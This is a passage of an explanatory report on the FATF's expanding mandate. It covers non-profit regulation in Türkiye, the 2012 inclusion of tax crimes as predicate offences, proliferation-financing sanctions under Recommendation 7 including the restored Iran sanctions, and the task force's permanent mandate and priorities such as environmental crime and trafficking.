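Assessors visited for the next full evaluation in November 2025, and the FATF published their report on 23 September 2026. Türkiye is now compliant or largely compliant with 38 of the 40 Recommendations, compared with 28 in 2019, according to Mondaq's *Türkiye's FATF 5th Round Mutual Evaluation Report Published* (2026). It is partially compliant with the other two, Recommendation 7, on sanctions against proliferation financing, and Recommendation 8. The FATF had raised both ratings to largely compliant after Law 7262, which combined the two subjects.

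The assessors applied the stricter text of November 2023, under which the same rules can receive a lower rating, so the poor rating does not prove that Turkish charities were worse off in 2025 than in 2023. The finance ministry concluded from the evaluation that the country had no strategic deficiencies and no risk of returning to the grey list, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ministry rules out gray-list risk after FATF review*. The ministry may well be right, because the FATF considers all the ratings together when it decides on listing, and a country with 38 good ratings can stay off the list despite a poor one for its treatment of charities.

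### Evidence from other countries

Reuters reported in August 2021 that at least five countries besides Türkiye had passed laws to meet FATF standards: Uganda, Serbia, India, Tanzania and Nigeria.

In *Counter-terrorism, 'policy laundering' and the FATF* (2012), the researcher Ben Hayes compared the grades for non-profit regulation in the FATF's evaluations of 159 countries. Only five countries had received the top grade. Two of them, Egypt and Tunisia, were under authoritarian rule when assessors visited. Egyptian officials at the time could dissolve an association, block its foreign grants or refuse to register it.

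Hayes's figures show that assessors were willing to give the highest rating to a system of heavy control, but they cannot show that the FATF caused such laws. Egypt controlled its associations tightly long before 2001, and a government that wants to restrict charities can find other excuses. The high rating was consistent with the Recommendation's wording at the time, since a state that can veto every foreign donation has done much to ensure that terrorists cannot misuse its charities.

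Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, conducted a later and broader inquiry. For her *Global Study on the Impact of Counter-Terrorism Measures on Civil Society and Civic Space* (2023), she consulted civil-society groups around the world and invited written submissions. She found that governments in every region were misusing counter-terrorism measures, including rules on terrorist financing, against civil society, and she considered the misuse systematic. Groups harmed by such measures are more likely to respond, so the study is better evidence of how widely the problem has spread geographically than of how many organisations it affects.

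The FATF began its own project on unintended consequences in 2021. The synopsis it published that October covers four problems: banks dropping whole classes of customers, people being left without financial services, the undue targeting of non-profits, and damage to human rights such as due process. The synopsis does not estimate how common these problems are, but the FATF had now accepted that the complaints about its standard were well founded.

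The standard also affects charities through their banks, which judge for themselves how a regulator will view a customer in a sector with its own terrorist-financing rule. In 2017 the Charity & Security Network, an American group that represents non-profits, published a survey of 305 US charities working abroad. Two-thirds reported difficulty with their banks. Some 37 per cent had experienced late transfers, and 6 per cent had lost an account. When banks would not send the money, 42 per cent of charities carried cash.

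The survey relies on the charities' own accounts, and they often cannot know why a transfer was late, partly because banks are not allowed to tell customers that they have reported them. The figure for cash is the most troubling for the FATF, because cash leaves investigators far less to follow than a bank transfer does. The FATF's standards also require countries to monitor cash crossing their borders.

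Turkish associations had similar trouble opening accounts and sending money, and the directorate held an online meeting with banks and non-profits about these problems. An association that cannot open an account also cannot legally make larger payments, since the law requires it to make them through a bank or the post office.

### Whether governments misapply the standard

The FATF has replied to its critics that governments have misunderstood the standard. When it announced the 2023 revision, it acknowledged that countries had applied disproportionate measures to non-profits. It also found that countries "often poorly apply" the risk-based approach, in a passage quoted in *Plenary approves revision of Recommendation 8 and new best practices* by FATF Platform, a coalition of non-profits that follows the FATF's work.

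This is largely fair for laws passed after 2016. Türkiye adopted Law 7262 more than four years after the FATF limited the standard to organisations that a country had identified as vulnerable. The Recommendation did not require notification rules for the whole sector, and the FATF criticised the law's breadth at its first opportunity.

The reply is less convincing for the previous fifteen years. A government that regulated every charity in 2005 could cite a text that called all of them particularly vulnerable. The detailed measures in the explanatory note were meant for the larger organisations, but assessors still gave Egypt the highest rating.

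If misunderstanding were the main cause, clearer wording should have led governments to repeal rules that went too far. A proper test would compare many countries' laws before and after each revision, but the Turkish record offers a partial test. The 2016 wording did not prevent Law 7262. In 2023 the FATF told Türkiye which provisions were disproportionate, and the government replied that it had not used the most serious of them. That is some reassurance to board members, but the interior minister still decides whether to use them.

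Türkiye mostly changed regulations, audit manuals and letters to auditors, which officials can rewrite without parliament's approval. Officials had good reason to stop there, because repealing the disproportionate provisions would have improved Türkiye's grade on only one of the forty Recommendations, and the country left the grey list without that improvement. A minister who repealed them would also be held responsible if a charity were later found to have paid for a bombing.

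## 1989 to 2012: tax crimes, first excluded and then included

The FATF took more than 22 years to add tax crimes to its mandate because governments had deliberately excluded them when they founded it in 1989. By comparison, it added terrorist financing within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks in 2001. Until February 2012, a country could comply with the FATF's standards even if its money laundering law covered no form of tax evasion.

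### The bargain of 1989

According to Public Eye, a Swiss campaign group, France proposed the FATF and the United States supported the idea. President François Mitterrand wanted to act against tax havens and economic crime in general, as well as drug money. The governments settled on a narrower scope, and Switzerland agreed to join only after being assured that tax was not part of the negotiations. Zoppei's law thesis, *Tax evasion as a predicate offence for money laundering* (2012), takes this account from a 2004 publication by Mark Pieth, a Swiss law professor.

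Pieth was writing fifteen years after the event. The G7's passage on laundering does not mention tax, so the assurance was probably informal. It is consistent with Swiss policy at the time. Foreign regulators had been describing Switzerland as an unregulated offshore centre, and in June 1989, a month before the summit, the government adopted a bill to make money laundering a crime. But Switzerland had resisted international action against tax evasion for decades, as had business groups and some larger countries with their own offshore interests.

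A practical argument for the bargain was that Swiss and Luxembourg banks held a great deal of foreigners' money, so a standard that both countries had helped to write would be more useful than a stricter one they ignored. The Council of Europe made a similar concession in its 1990 laundering treaty, which let a state refuse to help with another state's case if it concerned a tax offence.

### The fiscal excuse

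The exclusion soon got in the way of the FATF's original work. Suppose a banker in 1995 asks a customer why he moves $300,000 through three companies that have no staff, and the customer says that it saves tax. If tax evasion is not a predicate offence, this explanation involves no money laundering, and the banker may decide that he has nothing to report. A cocaine dealer could avoid being reported by giving the same explanation.

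This was known as the fiscal excuse. According to Zoppei, a 1998 United Nations report on financial havens listed the exemption for tax matters in many countries' money-laundering rules among the "key remaining facilitators of crime". The report did not recommend that countries make tax crimes predicate offences.

At a meeting in London in May of the same year, the G7 finance ministers (1998) asked that banks be required to report suspected crimes even where they thought a transaction involved a tax offence. They also wanted the agencies that received the reports to be free, "to the greatest extent possible", to pass information to their own tax authorities and make it available to those of other countries.

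The ministers made these requests alongside an initiative against harmful tax competition, the use by countries of preferential tax rules and secrecy to attract foreign money. Britain had inspired the initiative, according to the G8 Information Centre's *G7 Initiative on Harmful Tax Competition*, which reproduces the announcement. The initiative committed the G7 to "gathering more intelligence through money laundering systems" and sharing it among tax authorities.

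Only the change to reporting was needed to stop drug dealers from using the excuse. The other change was meant to help the tax authorities. The ministers therefore wanted to use laundering reports against tax evaders well before the FATF required any country to treat tax evasion as a source of criminal money. They did not ask the FATF to impose that requirement. They added the condition that tax authorities should not use the information in a way that made the laundering controls less effective.

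A month later the European Banking Federation told the European Commission that extending the laundering offence to tax would be counterproductive. It considered tax offences less serious than organised crime and feared for customers' privacy. It also thought the change would alienate countries otherwise committed to fighting organised crime, because some of them saw nothing wrong with money from tax evasion.

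The federation's most interesting objection was that tax fraud creates no identifiable asset. A dealer who sells cocaine gains new banknotes. A shopkeeper who hides some of his takings from the tax office only keeps money that his customers had already paid him, so the criminal part of his bank balance is hard to identify.

In 1999 the FATF adopted the change to reporting in a new interpretative note, which required banks to report suspicious transactions "regardless of whether they are also thought to involve tax matters". The FATF explained that launderers might otherwise claim a tax motive to deter banks from reporting them. The word "also" meant that a bank still had to suspect some other crime, which preserved the bargain of 1989.

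The FATF kept this rule when it revised the standards in 2003 and left tax crimes off its new list of designated categories of offences. So for thirteen years the standards required a bank to report a suspected drug dealer who claimed to be evading tax, but not a customer it believed was only evading tax.

### How the opposition weakened

Tom Blickman of the Transnational Institute, a research group, observes that governments gave tax evasion to other international bodies while the laundering rules expanded to organised crime and terrorism. In June 2000, about a week after the FATF published its first list of countries with poor laundering controls, the OECD named nearly three dozen tax havens. Liechtenstein was on both lists, but Swissinfo's *OECD names and shames tax havens* points out that Switzerland was on neither, despite its bank secrecy.

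Many countries included tax crimes before the FATF did. Zoppei uses a survey from 2000 to name twelve in Europe, including Austria, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. Some of their laws covered only tax fraud, and some required a link to a criminal group. Still, a large part of the FATF's membership had gone further than the standard, as it had with fraud and extortion before 1996.

Two United Nations treaties, the Palermo Convention of 2000 and a convention against corruption signed in 2003, also barred states from refusing legal assistance to foreign investigators solely because a case involves tax.

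The financial crisis then put pressure on Switzerland. Swissinfo's *Move to blacklist Switzerland as tax haven* reports that the French and German finance ministers called for the country to be added to the OECD's list of uncooperative tax havens, which at the time contained only Liechtenstein, Andorra and Monaco. In April 2009 the G20 declared that the era of banking secrecy was over, and Switzerland accepted that it would have to relax its rules.

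The FATF began reviewing its standards that same year. The timing suggests that the country most closely associated with the exclusion could no longer defend it, although other members may have changed their minds for their own reasons.

### The consultations of 2010 and 2011

In 2010 the FATF announced that it was considering making tax crimes a predicate offence and invited comments. After a second round of consultation, it had received more than 140 written submissions on the revision as a whole. Some financial associations broadly supported the tax proposal, but many others, including those representing lawyers, accountants and similar professions, had doubts or rejected it.

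Many of their objections concerned cost. Small firms said they lacked the staff and expertise to look for tax offences, and respondents expected the costs of the work to exceed its benefits. Some also objected in principle, because they thought it was the state's job to make sure people paid their taxes.

Others doubted that a bank could recognise the crime. Tax avoidance lowers a tax bill legally and evasion does so illegally, but the two can look identical to a bank. A company that sends its licence fees to a subsidiary in a low-tax country may be doing either. Whether it is evasion may also depend on foreign law, so a bank with customers from forty countries would need some knowledge of forty tax systems. Respondents predicted that banks would protect themselves by reporting every company that dealt with a low-tax country.

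Timing was also a problem. A suspicious transaction report is most useful on the day the money moves, but the tax office may not check a return until much later, and the courts may then take years to decide whether the taxpayer broke the law. As long as tax crimes are not predicate offences, the restaurant owner who deposits 9,000 dollars from diners every Monday is depositing clean money. Once tax crimes are included, it matters whether he declares the takings, but he may not file that return until the following year, and the bank will probably never see it.

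Lawyers also worried that prosecutors who could choose between a tax charge and a laundering charge might choose laundering to get around the safeguards for defendants in tax cases. Insurance associations asked whether they would have to report people who had evaded trivial sums or claimed deductions without receipts.

Non-governmental organisations mostly welcomed the proposal, and some argued that every citizen is a victim of tax evasion. Christian Aid, a British charity, had already estimated that developing countries lost $160 billion a year to tax evasion by companies. In 2005 the American researcher Raymond Baker had estimated that $1 trillion to $1.6 trillion of dirty money crossed borders each year, about two-thirds of it from commercial dealings, many of them designed to evade tax. These figures are rough at best, because nobody can observe hidden money directly.

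The organisations also answered the banks' complaint about foreign tax law, saying that a bank only has to report a suspicion, not decide whether its customer committed a tax crime. This is correct, and it applies to every other predicate offence too, but it does not remove the risk of too many reports. Many honest companies and families have accounts abroad or pay advisers to reduce their tax, so a bank that treats these things as suspicious will mostly report people who have done nothing illegal.

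Banks complained that there was no internationally accepted definition of a tax crime. Non-governmental organisations shared this concern and asked the FATF to write a definition, because they feared that countries would otherwise adopt incompatible ones and keep refusing each other's requests for help.

### The text of February 2012

The FATF published the revised standards on 16 February 2012. It added "tax crimes (related to direct taxes and indirect taxes)" to the designated categories of offences. Direct taxes include income tax and corporation tax, while value added tax and excise duties are indirect.

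In its reply to the consultation, the FATF said it had weighed the private sector's concerns against the growing threat from laundering the proceeds of tax crimes. It had therefore limited the change to serious tax crimes and left countries some flexibility over which offences to include.

The limit met the banks' request to leave out minor offences. But the FATF did not provide a common definition, so each country decides which conduct is a tax crime and what makes it serious, as it does for the other categories. A taxpayer who simply leaves income off his return may commit a crime in one country and an administrative offence in another, where the tax office can fine him without involving a prosecutor.

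Governments would have struggled to agree on a definition, because they would first have had to agree on what their tax laws should punish. The compromise made it possible to adopt the category in 2012, but it left the problem with foreign requests partly unsolved.

### An undeclared account before and after the change

Suppose a dentist takes €50,000 a year in cash from patients and does not declare it. His accountant sets up a company abroad and pays the cash into the company's account at a foreign bank. After eight years the account holds €400,000. At a tax rate of 40 per cent, the dentist has evaded €160,000. The account manager notices that the company has no business and that the dentist wants no letters sent to his home. She suspects tax evasion and has no reason to suspect anything else.

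Assume that neither country counted tax crimes as predicate offences before 2012, and that both do so now. The OECD's *Fighting Tax Crime*, a guide for governments, describes the general effects of such a change on reporting, prosecution and foreign help. Applied to the dentist, they look like this:

| Who acts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The foreign bank | Has to know who owns the company, but need not report a suspicion that concerns only tax | Has to report the suspicion |
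| The financial intelligence unit there | Receives no report | Can pass the report to tax investigators and alert its counterpart in the dentist's country |
| The prosecutor in the dentist's country | Can charge the dentist with tax evasion, if she finds out about it | Can also bring laundering charges, including against the accountant |
| The foreign state, when she asks for bank records | May refuse because the case is about tax | Should help as it would in other laundering cases, if it also regards the conduct as a crime |

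The bank asks the dentist nothing new, because it already had his name and the company's papers under its know-your-customer duty, but these records can now lead to a tax investigation. Italy had linked such records to tax more directly in 2007, when it allowed the authorities to use for tax purposes the information that businesses had collected under the money-laundering rules.

The change may be more serious for the accountant than for his client. Laundering can be easier to prove against a professional adviser, because the prosecutor does not have to show that the adviser committed the tax offence. The penalties can also be higher. In Italy, according to Zoppei's account of the law in 2012, laundering carried four to twelve years in prison, more than tax offences did.

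At that time, however, Italian law did not punish people for laundering the proceeds of their own crimes, so the dentist would have faced only the tax charge, while the accountant could have faced the longer sentence for laundering. An amnesty for the dentist would not have helped the accountant. In 2005 Italy's supreme court held that laundering proceedings could continue even though the taxpayer's offences had been forgiven under a voluntary disclosure programme.

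The European Banking Federation's 1998 objection also applies to confiscation. Patients paid the dentist €400,000 for treatment he did provide, so one can argue that his crime produced only the €160,000 he should have paid in tax. A court can calculate that amount but cannot identify which euros make it up, because they are mixed with the rest of the balance.

The outcome still depends on how the foreign country defines tax crimes. If it counts tax evasion as a crime only when the taxpayer uses forged documents, the dentist's failure to declare his cash may not qualify. The bank might then have nothing to report, and the prosecutor's request could fail, as it would have before 2012.

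### Uptake and effects

All but one of the jurisdictions that the OECD surveyed have made tax crimes predicate offences. The exception is Honduras. The OECD sorts the others by method:

| How the country includes tax crimes | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| All crimes are predicate offences | 16 | France, New Zealand, South Africa, United Kingdom |
| List of offences | 4 | Germany, Israel |
| Penalty or seriousness threshold | 3 | Australia, Canada |
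| Combination | 3 | Japan, Switzerland |

The FATF was not responsible for all of this. According to Zoppei, twelve countries already covered tax offences in 2000, and ten of them are among these 26. A country that counts all crimes as predicate offences would also have included criminal tax evasion whether or not the FATF had added it to the list. New Zealand, which used a penalty threshold in the 1990s, now counts all crimes.

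The change also had support within the European Union. In 2012 the European Commission consulted governments, businesses and civil-society groups on its money-laundering directive, and tax crimes drew more responses than any other subject. Most were in favour of including them, partly because many member states' laundering laws already covered the proceeds of all crimes. A minority wanted a threshold that would exclude mistakes on tax returns and legitimate tax planning.

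Nearly all the jurisdictions in the OECD's survey reported that including tax crimes had helped them. They most often mentioned better cooperation between agencies, such as joint work on cases and greater awareness of tax crime among the police and in the private sector. Many said they had better access to information, particularly through suspicious transaction reports. Some said prosecutions had become easier or more numerous.

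These answers were unsurprising, because the respondents were tax authorities and the change gave them more information and more partners, while banks and other businesses paid for much of the additional work. The tax authorities were well placed to know whether the financial intelligence unit now responded to their requests, but poorly placed to judge how many harmless customers banks had reported or how much the checks had cost.

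The OECD's chapter does not give the number of tax-related reports, the number of resulting cases or the amount of tax governments recovered. Without these figures, it is impossible to tell whether banks are sending too many reports, as respondents predicted in 2010, or whether governments have collected the revenue campaigners hoped for.

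## Since 2007: proliferation financing and sanctions evasion

In 2007 the FATF began work on proliferation financing, which means providing funds or financial services for the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It moved far more slowly than it had on terrorist financing, and for five years it issued only guidance and studies. The rule it adopted in 2012 covers a small part of the subject. It requires countries to freeze the assets of people and organisations that the UN Security Council has named.

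### The Security Council's resolutions

The Security Council had already gone further in resolution 1540 of 2004, which required every country to prohibit non-state actors, such as terrorist groups and private smuggling networks, from making, acquiring or transferring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and from financing such activities. Countries also had to control exports of related materials and the funds and services supporting those exports. The resolution has no list of names, so each government has to find out for itself who is breaking the rules.

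Two years later the Council began to act against particular countries, passing resolution 1718 after North Korea's first nuclear test and resolution 1737 after Iran refused to stop enriching uranium. These and later resolutions created lists of people and companies whose assets every country had to freeze. The Council also banned some kinds of financing for Iran's nuclear programme whether or not the recipient was on a list. Such bans are called "activity-based" because they depend on what the money pays for.

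In June 2007 the FATF issued a paper on the financial parts of the resolutions, and that October it issued another on the activity-based bans, according to FATF's *The Implementation of Financial Provisions of United Nations Security Council Resolutions*. In 2008 it extended its mandate to "new and emerging threats such as proliferation financing", in the words of MENAFATF, its regional body for the Middle East and North Africa. The FATF published a study of smugglers' methods that June and set up a project team in October to draw up policy options.

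### Doubts about what banks can see

The team set out its options in FATF's *Combating Proliferation Financing* (2010). It found no agreed definition of proliferation financing and proposed a broad one. The definition covers providing funds or financial services that are used, "in whole or in part", to make, acquire, export, transport or use these weapons, their means of delivery or related materials, in breach of national law or international obligations. Related materials include dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

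Banks have difficulty recognising dual-use goods because they usually have only a payment message and perhaps an invoice, while an export-control office has engineers and a list of technical limits. The team therefore concluded that financial measures could supplement export controls but not replace them. Reports to the UN suggested that only about 80 of 192 countries applied export controls, so a bank in one of the others would have no export-control office to consult.

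Several banks the team consulted, and some of its own members, feared that governments would demand more vigilance than banks could manage. A bank might then stop serving a whole manufacturing sector or country, creating an embargo that no government had chosen. Or it might demand a letter from the export-control office for every sale, including those that needed no licence, leaving the office no time for suspicious ones. ICSA's *Comment on FATF preliminary report regarding policy options for combating proliferation financing* (2009), a letter from an association of securities-industry bodies, likewise called export controls "a major part of the solution".

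The argument for involving banks was that payments leave records in places where customs officers have no authority. A German inspector cannot search a front company in another country, but a payment from that company may identify it and lead investigators to the real buyer. The United States had also frozen assets to counter proliferation and considered this very effective. WMD Junction's *International Task Force Takes Aim at Illicit Proliferation Funding* cites the $25 million frozen in 2005 at Banco Delta Asia, a Macau bank with North Korean business.

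In June 2011, the FATF was still discussing "whether and to what extent" the sanctions it required against terrorists should also cover proliferation financing, according to an FATF consultation paper quoted by WMD Junction.

### Recommendation 7

In February 2012 the members agreed on Recommendation 7. It requires countries to apply targeted financial sanctions, as they do against terrorists, to everyone the Security Council has designated under its resolutions on the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In practice this means the lists for North Korea and Iran.

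The FATF left out both resolution 1540 and the activity-based bans, although it had written guidance on those bans in 2007. Countries still have to obey them as members of the United Nations, but FATF assessors do not grade them on it. The resulting standard is much narrower than the one for terrorist financing:

| What the FATF requires | Terrorist financing | Proliferation financing |
|---|---|---|
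| Make it a crime | Yes | No |
| Freeze assets of people on UN lists | Yes | Yes |
| Keep a national list as well | Yes | No |
| Have banks report suspicions of it | Yes | No |
| Assess the risk | Since 2012 | Since 2020, and only the risk that the UN asset freezes fail |

This was a defensible answer to the banks' objections. Banks can compare customers with a list, and assessors can check that they have done so. A general duty to detect proliferation financing would have required bank employees to judge the purpose of industrial goods. However, comparing names with a list works only when the people on it trade under their own names.

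### A payment for vacuum pumps

Suppose a manufacturer near Stuttgart makes vacuum pumps that food companies use to freeze-dry coffee. Such pumps can also be used in a uranium enrichment plant. A North Korean trading company on the UN list wants twelve of them. It pays a shopkeeper in a third country to register a food-machinery company in his name, and the new company orders the pumps for €180,000. The payment comes from another company, which the shopkeeper describes as a business partner.

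The manufacturer's bank checks the names of the shopkeeper's company, the paying company and the sending bank against the UN list. It finds no match and credits the money that afternoon. The pumps go to a free-trade zone, where somebody changes the shipping papers, and then to North Korea.

Recommendation 7 covers this payment. The freeze extends to the assets of anyone acting on behalf of a listed company, so the bank should have blocked the €180,000. But nothing in its records connects the shopkeeper to North Korea. His own bank may have followed the know-your-customer rules perfectly, since his passport is real and he legally owns the company.

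The bank could ask for the invoice, but its employee would learn very little from an entry reading "12 vacuum pumps". The export-control office could learn more from the technical specifications, but only if the manufacturer had to apply for a licence. The manufacturer might not have to apply if the pumps fell just below the limit for controlled goods.

If the shopkeeper is instead buying for a private network like the one run by A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad, there may be nobody in the network on a UN list. In that case Recommendation 7 does not apply, however dangerous the buyer is, and only resolution 1540 does.

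### The 2020 amendments

The FATF tried to deal with sanctions evasion in October 2020, after the G20 called for stronger action in 2019. According to FATF (2020), the plenary amended Recommendations 1 and 2 to require countries and private firms to identify, assess and act to reduce the risk of "potential breaches, non-implementation or evasion" of the sanctions in Recommendation 7. The amendments also require government agencies to coordinate their work better.

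A breach occurs when, for example, a bank lets a listed person use his account. Non-implementation might mean that a government takes three weeks to tell banks about a newly listed name. The vacuum pumps are a case of evasion. After assessing this risk, the manufacturer's bank might look more closely at orders where the buyer is a company only a few months old, a different company pays, and the goods go to a free-trade zone. Many honest distributors would fit this description, but the bank would have a reason to ask who was going to use the pumps.

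RUSI's *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back* welcomes the change but criticises its scope. By then, the Security Council had responded to front companies with wider activity-based bans and had restricted most trade with North Korea because the revenue could pay for weapons. An assessment limited to asset freezes misses much of this. The commentary also warns that a narrow requirement could discourage countries from doing more. The United States, Namibia, Gibraltar and Latvia had assessed their exposure before the FATF required it, and some of their assessments covered more than the evasion of asset freezes.

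A survey by RUSI and an association of anti-money-laundering specialists found that large international banks had put considerable effort into proliferation financing, while smaller banks had generally never treated it as a separate risk. Someone buying vacuum pumps for North Korea would therefore have had good reason to use a small bank.

### The study of 2025

FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (June 2025) reports that 89 of the 194 jurisdictions assessed by April 2025, or 46 per cent, were only partially compliant or not compliant with Recommendation 7. Another 79 were largely compliant, and 26 were fully compliant.

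The ratings for effectiveness were worse. Assessors judged that 16 per cent of jurisdictions were applying the sanctions with high or substantial effectiveness. The figure was 45 per cent among the FATF's 38 member countries and territories, which wrote the rule, and 10 per cent among the 156 others.

Most countries told the FATF that they had assessed their risk or were doing so. But nearly half of those that answered its questionnaire did not confirm whether they had any weaknesses, and six had concluded that they had none. Some countries considered their exposure low because they were far from North Korea or did not trade with it. The FATF accepts that these factors can reduce the risk, but points out that sanctions evaders use intermediaries in third countries.

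The methods countries described fall into four groups: using intermediaries, hiding who owns a company, using virtual assets and other new technology, and exploiting shipping. North Korea has stolen billions of dollars from virtual-asset companies through cyberattacks, including $1.5 billion from the exchange ByBit in February 2025. Banks cannot prevent such thefts by checking names, but exchanges may be able to freeze some of the money when the thieves try to convert it.

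North Korea also earns money from wigs and false eyelashes, which made up nearly 60 per cent of its exports to one neighbouring country in the first half of 2024. Factories in that country finish the goods and export them. UN sanctions do not ban buying them, but some of the North Korean firms that make them belong to organisations on the UN list. A beauty shop that buys these eyelashes from a wholesaler may help pay for missiles without breaking any rule it could reasonably know about.

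The UN's information is also getting worse. According to FATF, the UN had not added a name to its North Korean list for years. A front company registered in 2024 is therefore unlikely to appear on it. The panel of experts that monitored the sanctions ceased to exist in 2024, after the Security Council failed to renew its mandate. Many countries had relied on the panel's reports for their risk assessments. In the same year, North Korea and Russia signed a treaty that provides for closer banking ties.

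### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

When the FATF published the study, Recommendation 7 applied only to North Korea. The Security Council had endorsed an agreement in 2015 under which Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, and the remaining UN asset freezes on Iran ended in October 2023.

The agreement included a way to bring the sanctions back, usually called snapback. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered it on 28 August 2025 by notifying the Security Council that Iran was seriously violating the agreement, according to the UK Government's *UK reimposes UN sanctions on Iran* (2025). The old resolutions would return automatically unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep the sanctions relief. The Council did not, and six resolutions applied again from 27 September. The United Kingdom restored 121 designations of people and organisations.

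A month later, *Update Re application of UN Security Council Resolutions related to Iran* confirmed that the change "directly impacts the scope" of the FATF's standards. Recommendation 7 covers whatever proliferation sanctions the Security Council has in force, so the plenary did not have to vote on including Iran. The FATF only had to update some references. Assessors now check whether countries freeze the assets of listed Iranians, and a government that repealed its rules on Iran after October 2023 needs them again.

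Iran maintains that the resolution endorsing the agreement expired on 18 October 2025 and that no further restrictions bind it, according to the trade publication Power Technology. Russia's ambassador to the UN said his government would not recognise or enforce the restored sanctions, according to *US and G7 move to enforce UN snapback on Iran*, a page on the news aggregator Particle News. The FATF has taken the opposite position, so a country that follows Russia's example can expect a lower rating.

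### UN sanctions and national sanctions

Many governments also impose sanctions of their own. When the UN sanctions on Iran returned, the European Union relisted the UN's targets along with others that it had previously chosen itself, and so went "well beyond" what the UN required, according to Baker McKenzie's *Sanctions on Iran reinstated following triggering of JCPOA snapback by E3*. Recommendation 7 covers the UN's targets but not those that only the EU has listed:

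| Who is under sanctions | Covered by Recommendation 7 in June 2025? | Covered after 27 September 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| A North Korean company on the UN list | Yes | Yes |
| An Iranian company on the restored UN list | No | Yes |
| An Iranian bank that only the EU has listed | No | No |
| A Russian bank that the EU and the United States have listed | No | No |

The 2025 study covers all four kinds of case. The FATF had planned this from the start. Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF consults on best practices in mitigating proliferation financing risks* (2025) shows that the consultation that February already included national sanctions that the FATF's standards do not cover. Many countries had named Iran and Russia as threats, and the study describes how both evade sanctions that the Security Council had not imposed or had lifted. It ends by listing warning signs for banks, such as shell companies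 and customers whose internet address does not match their stated location.

The FATF can fairly reply that it has kept the legal distinction clear. It repeats in the study that it is not redefining Recommendation 7, creating new obligations or endorsing any country's national sanctions. A government that ignores every American and European sanction on Russia can still comply fully with Recommendation 7. Studying these cases together also made practical sense, because a front company that buys vacuum pumps for Iran works in much the same way as one that buys them for North Korea. The material on Iran became directly relevant to the standard just three months after the study was published.

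The distinction is less clear in a bank. A compliance officer in a country without sanctions on Russia may, out of caution, apply the warning signs to every customer and refuse payments that are legal there. Large international banks already follow American and European lists because they do business in those markets, so the study probably changes their behaviour less than that of smaller banks elsewhere.

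Other FATF rules can help enforce national sanctions without mentioning them. In June 2025 the plenary also revised Recommendation 16, which governs the information that travels with a payment. The U.S. Treasury said the revision would help financial institutions combat "fraud and sanctions evasion". Accurate details about the sender help institutions check payments against American sanctions lists as much as against UN ones.

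The claim that the FATF is blurring the line is therefore justified for its guidance and studies, but not for its ratings. This could change if the FATF acts on the study's proposal to add an official definition of proliferation financing to its glossary within five years. The definition the project team proposed in 2010 includes financing in breach of national laws as well as international obligations. Adopting it would not by itself extend Recommendation 7, because the Recommendation's text refers to the Security Council, but members who wanted a wider duty would already have an agreed definition to work from.

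## Since 2012: a permanent mandate and new priorities, from environmental crime to fraud

The February 2012 revision was the last to add a new purpose to the FATF's standards. Since then, its members have made the task force permanent and given much more weight to crimes that were already on its list of designated categories, such as environmental crime and fraud.

### How a temporary body became permanent

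The task force completed the job the G7 had given it when it issued its report in February 1990. Governments reconvened it that year, extended its mandate by five years in 1994 and later extended it again to August 2004.

In 2004 ministers renewed the mandate for eight years, the longest term until then, according to BFSB's *FATF Renews Mandate*. They justified the longer term by the addition of terrorist financing to the mandate in 2001 and the need for stability. The members also saw a risk of losing focus, and they allowed for a review halfway through.

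The next mandate ran from 2012 to 2020, but in April 2019 ministers made it open-ended, writing that the FATF had evolved "from a temporary forum to a sustained public and political commitment". Previously, the FATF would have closed at the end of a term unless its members agreed to continue. Closing it now requires a decision by consensus, so a single member could keep it open. The change may make little practical difference, since ministers had renewed the mandate every time it came up, but they no longer have a deadline for deciding whether the work is worth continuing.

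The 2019 mandate also leaves room for new subjects. The first task it gives the FATF is to identify and analyse money laundering, terrorist financing and "other threats to the integrity of the financial system", which it does not define. The clause on writing the Recommendations names only money laundering and the financing of terrorism and proliferation. But in a later clause the members commit to developing standards, guidance and other policy against those three and "other threats".

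The FATF can therefore study almost any misuse of the financial system without going back to ministers, and a member that wanted standards on a fourth subject could cite the later clause. So far the FATF has hardly needed this freedom, because any crime that makes money can come under its standards through money laundering, and most of the serious ones were on the list by 2012.

### How a crime becomes a priority

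The FATF can give a predicate offence higher priority without changing a rule. It usually starts with a study of laundering methods, for which officials collect cases from police forces and financial intelligence units. The list of *FATF typology reports* kept by the Eurasian Group, a regional body, includes studies of Afghan opiates (2014), gold (2015) and illicit tobacco.

The officials use the cases to draw up risk indicators, which are signs of the crime that a bank can look for in its customers' payments. The FATF may then publish guidance on how governments and banks should respond. Finally, assessors can ask during mutual evaluations whether a country has assessed its risk from the crime and whether its money-laundering investigations reflect that risk.

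Environmental crime has gone through most of these steps. It joined the designated categories in 2003. A country that made illegal logging a predicate offence that year complied with this part of the standard even if its prosecutors never looked for the loggers' money. In 2020 the FATF published a study of money laundering and the illegal wildlife trade, which included risk indicators and found that governments rarely traced the money in such cases. A second study in 2021 covered environmental crime more broadly, including illegal logging, illegal mining and waste trafficking. That October the plenary clarified the glossary definition.

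Suppose a bank in an East African port has 3,000 business customers. After the wildlife study, it sets its software to flag food exporters that pay unusually high freight charges and receive money from people with no connection to the food trade. The software flags 60 companies, one of which hides pangolin scales in sacks of cashew nuts. The other 59 have to produce invoices, and some wait a week for their money.

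The law did not change in this example. The bank could have ignored the indicators, but its regulator might later have asked why. Indicators can therefore take up honest customers' time even though the FATF never made them compulsory.

The last step puts pressure on governments. Assessors judge effectiveness against the risks a country faces, so they are likely to criticise a heavily forested country that has widespread illegal logging but no related laundering cases, even if its statute has not changed since 2003. A low rating can help to put that country on the grey list. Assessors would probably not raise logging with a desert state that had the same statute and no such cases.

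### Trafficking and exploitation

The FATF has treated several crimes against people in the same way. It published studies of the money from human trafficking in 2018 and from migrant smuggling in 2022. Both crimes had been designated categories since 2003. Smugglers often take payment through hawala dealers, who can hold the fee until the migrant arrives, so banks may have no record of the payment.

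A study of online child sexual exploitation followed in 2025. Payments for live-streamed abuse can be very small, so software that looks for large sums will miss them. A year later, 75 per cent of the countries the FATF surveyed had taken up the issue at national level, according to Asianet Newsable's *FATF Plenary in Mexico City Declares War on Global Fraud Epidemic*. This figure does not measure how many offenders they have caught or children they have protected.

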